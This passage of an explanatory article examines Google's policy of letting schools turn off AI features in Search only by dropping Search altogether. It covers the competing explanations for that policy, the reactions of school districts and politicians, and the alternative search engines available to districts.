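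| Keep Search without AI | Not offered | Not offered |

Only the measure in the third row could change the homework finding. If it works, a student who pastes in a worksheet on a school account will get questions and hints instead of the table of answers the Institute's testers got.

But the announcement leaves some doubt about how much this will cover. Google said Search would guide students "when our systems understand a student is looking for certain types of homework help", and gave the examples of a complex physics problem and a request for help with a book report. So even on a school account, Google has to recognize the homework before it holds back the answer. It hasn't said which types count, or what a student will see when its systems miss one, as they might with a single typed equation.

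Schools that reject AI won't get the guided version, which is consistent, since Guided Learning is itself AI. The districts most worried about AI doing homework are therefore choosing between a product they haven't seen and going without Google Search.

### Why won't Google separate them?

Google gave two reasons for its policy. The first was that schools should control AI in their classrooms. This explains why the products will be off by default, but not why schools can't have the links alone, which would give them more control.

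Phillips told Meltzer that AI is deeply integrated into Search and cannot just be turned off. He said a school that "simply wants AI off" can choose not to have Search at all.

The districts' complaint is about answers that do the student's work, and Google already leaves those out when someone types "-ai" or chooses the "Web" filter. Making either option permanent for student accounts would take engineering work, but it is hard to believe that Google couldn't do it. Ross similarly writes that deep integration doesn't establish that a search option without generative AI is technically impossible. Removing all AI from search may well be harder, because Google could be using it to interpret queries and rank pages, and taking that out might mean maintaining an older search engine for schools.

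Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade before leaving in 2022, gives another explanation in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Large online publishers had sued Google under antitrust law, arguing that AI Overviews hurt their business and were a separate product from Search. A judge dismissed the cases after deciding, by Pizzo's account, that Search and AI are one integrated product. Pizzo said an off switch for schools would be "evidence that they can be separated" and would undermine Google's victory.

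The theory fits Google's odd policy of withdrawing Search from a classroom rather than showing it without AI. But Pizzo had left Google four years earlier and was guessing. Antitrust experts NPR asked weren't entirely convinced but didn't dismiss the idea, and Google didn't answer NPR's questions about it. Another problem with the theory is that the "-ai" trick already lets people use Search without AI answers, and Google hasn't removed it.

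Critics offered a simpler explanation, that Google wants children to get used to its AI. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg he guessed that Google was "doubling down" for business reasons, to push people into using AI. Rogelberg also cites a 2020 internal Google presentation about getting students used to its products, which included the line "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Google said the documents containing that line "mischaracterized our work". The presentation predates AI Overviews by years, so it shows at most that Google had thought of schools as a source of future customers.

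When Eng asked why Google wouldn't offer schools a version without AI, the company referred her to the announcement, which doesn't answer the question. In 2025 a Google representative had told Axios that people find AI Overviews helpful and search more often because of them. That is a reason to show them to adults, but it has little bearing on whether a seventh-grade teacher should be able to turn them off.

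### How districts and officials responded

Jodi Carreon, who runs the national group Schools Beyond Screens, told NPR she was excited when she first read that schools could turn off AI for students, but then she learned about the condition. She said that "parents are angry."

New York had the most to lose from the policy because its moratorium covers every student through eighth grade. Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused Google of trying to "use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". If the new control works by group, as the "Search and Assistant" setting does, the city could turn Search on for high schools and leave it off for younger students, but its middle schools would still be without Google Search.

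In Los Angeles, school board member Kelly Gonez called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She thought it was deliberately timed to follow AI restrictions in the country's two largest districts. The timing suggests retaliation, but the default-off part of the announcement gave those districts something they wanted, so it wasn't purely retaliation.

To keep AI answers blocked from 2027, Los Angeles would have to turn on Search, AI included, and then remove the AI with outside software. Google doesn't appear to have said whether it will tolerate this, and the published terms don't mention schools that do it. If Google tolerates it, the ultimatum matters much less to any district that can afford the software.

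Chicago's school district told Eng in early November that it hadn't decided how to respond. Earlier in the year, it had dropped a plan to use Gemini in high school classrooms, though it still used at least one AI-assisted reading program. At least 11 people who had just won seats on its school board had signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI. Karen Zaccor, a reelected member, was preparing a resolution with parents' groups. By December, Altavena counted Chicago and Los Angeles among the districts resisting Google.

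National politicians also criticized the policy, though their criticism did not compel Google to act. Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion", and Senator Ed Markey wrote to Google's chief executive demanding that the company let schools disable AI without losing Search. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using a search monopoly to coerce schools.

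The federal government has more leverage because it subsidizes schools' internet access. Meltzer reports that the Trump administration was considering requiring schools that receive the subsidies to limit technology or let parents opt out. Opting out individual children would be awkward under Google's terms, because a child whose parents refused AI would presumably also have to do without Google Search while the rest of the class used it.

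Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has long worked with Google's education products, likes the company but thought it had handled this badly. He told NPR that Google "should have just plainly said, 'Our bad.'" He expected it to listen to feedback. As of December 8, Google didn't appear to have offered schools Search without AI.

### Was the dispute about homework?

Schools and parents can partly switch the AI answers off. Google said its changes would help students work through problems "without skipping straight to answers", which is close to the Institute's complaint about AI Mode. Parents' groups and reporters also raised concerns about homework. Eng says one of the main concerns in Chicago is that students use AI and its overviews to do assignments and write essays.

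The officials, Mamdani, Khan, Sanders and Markey, objected mostly to a company deciding what schools must accept. Their objection would apply even if AI Mode had refused all 180 assignments. NPR explained Common Sense Media's poor rating of the AI answers by citing unsafe content and false information, but not homework.

Eisha Buch, head of teaching and learning at Common Sense Media, told Meltzer that Google was forcing schools "to choose between learning and keeping kids safe". She called it a "choice that isn't really a choice" because hardly any school would give up Google Search. She wanted Google to let schools turn off AI Overviews and keep the rest. That request is too narrow for homework, because a school that turned off only AI Overviews would still have AI Mode, the feature that finished every assignment.

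### Would another search engine help?

Students could still search the web without Google. Ross points out that alternatives exist, but that districts would have to check each one's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their systems.

Other search engines also have AI summaries, so a district that switched from Google in a hurry could replace one source of finished answers with another. It would need a search engine whose AI an administrator can turn off for everyone, preferably one where students can't turn it back on. The district would also have to keep blocking stand-alone chatbots, as many already do.

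A school that did all this would remove the AI answers from searches on its own laptops. Students would get links again, and a student searching for the causes of the First World War would have to read a source to find them. The results might be worse than Google's, which would matter to someone writing a research paper but hardly at all to someone solving equations.

Elementary schools could manage with less access to the open web, since young children have less reason to search it and library databases cover much of what a fourth grader needs to look up. High school students need a wider range of sources and are more likely to have a phone that the school doesn't manage.

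At home, parents can make the same switch, but blocking Google in Family Link leaves a child free to use other sites, including chatbots, unless the parent blocks those too. A parent can probably keep this up with a 10-year-old, but has to rely mainly on conversation with a 15-year-old who has declined supervision.
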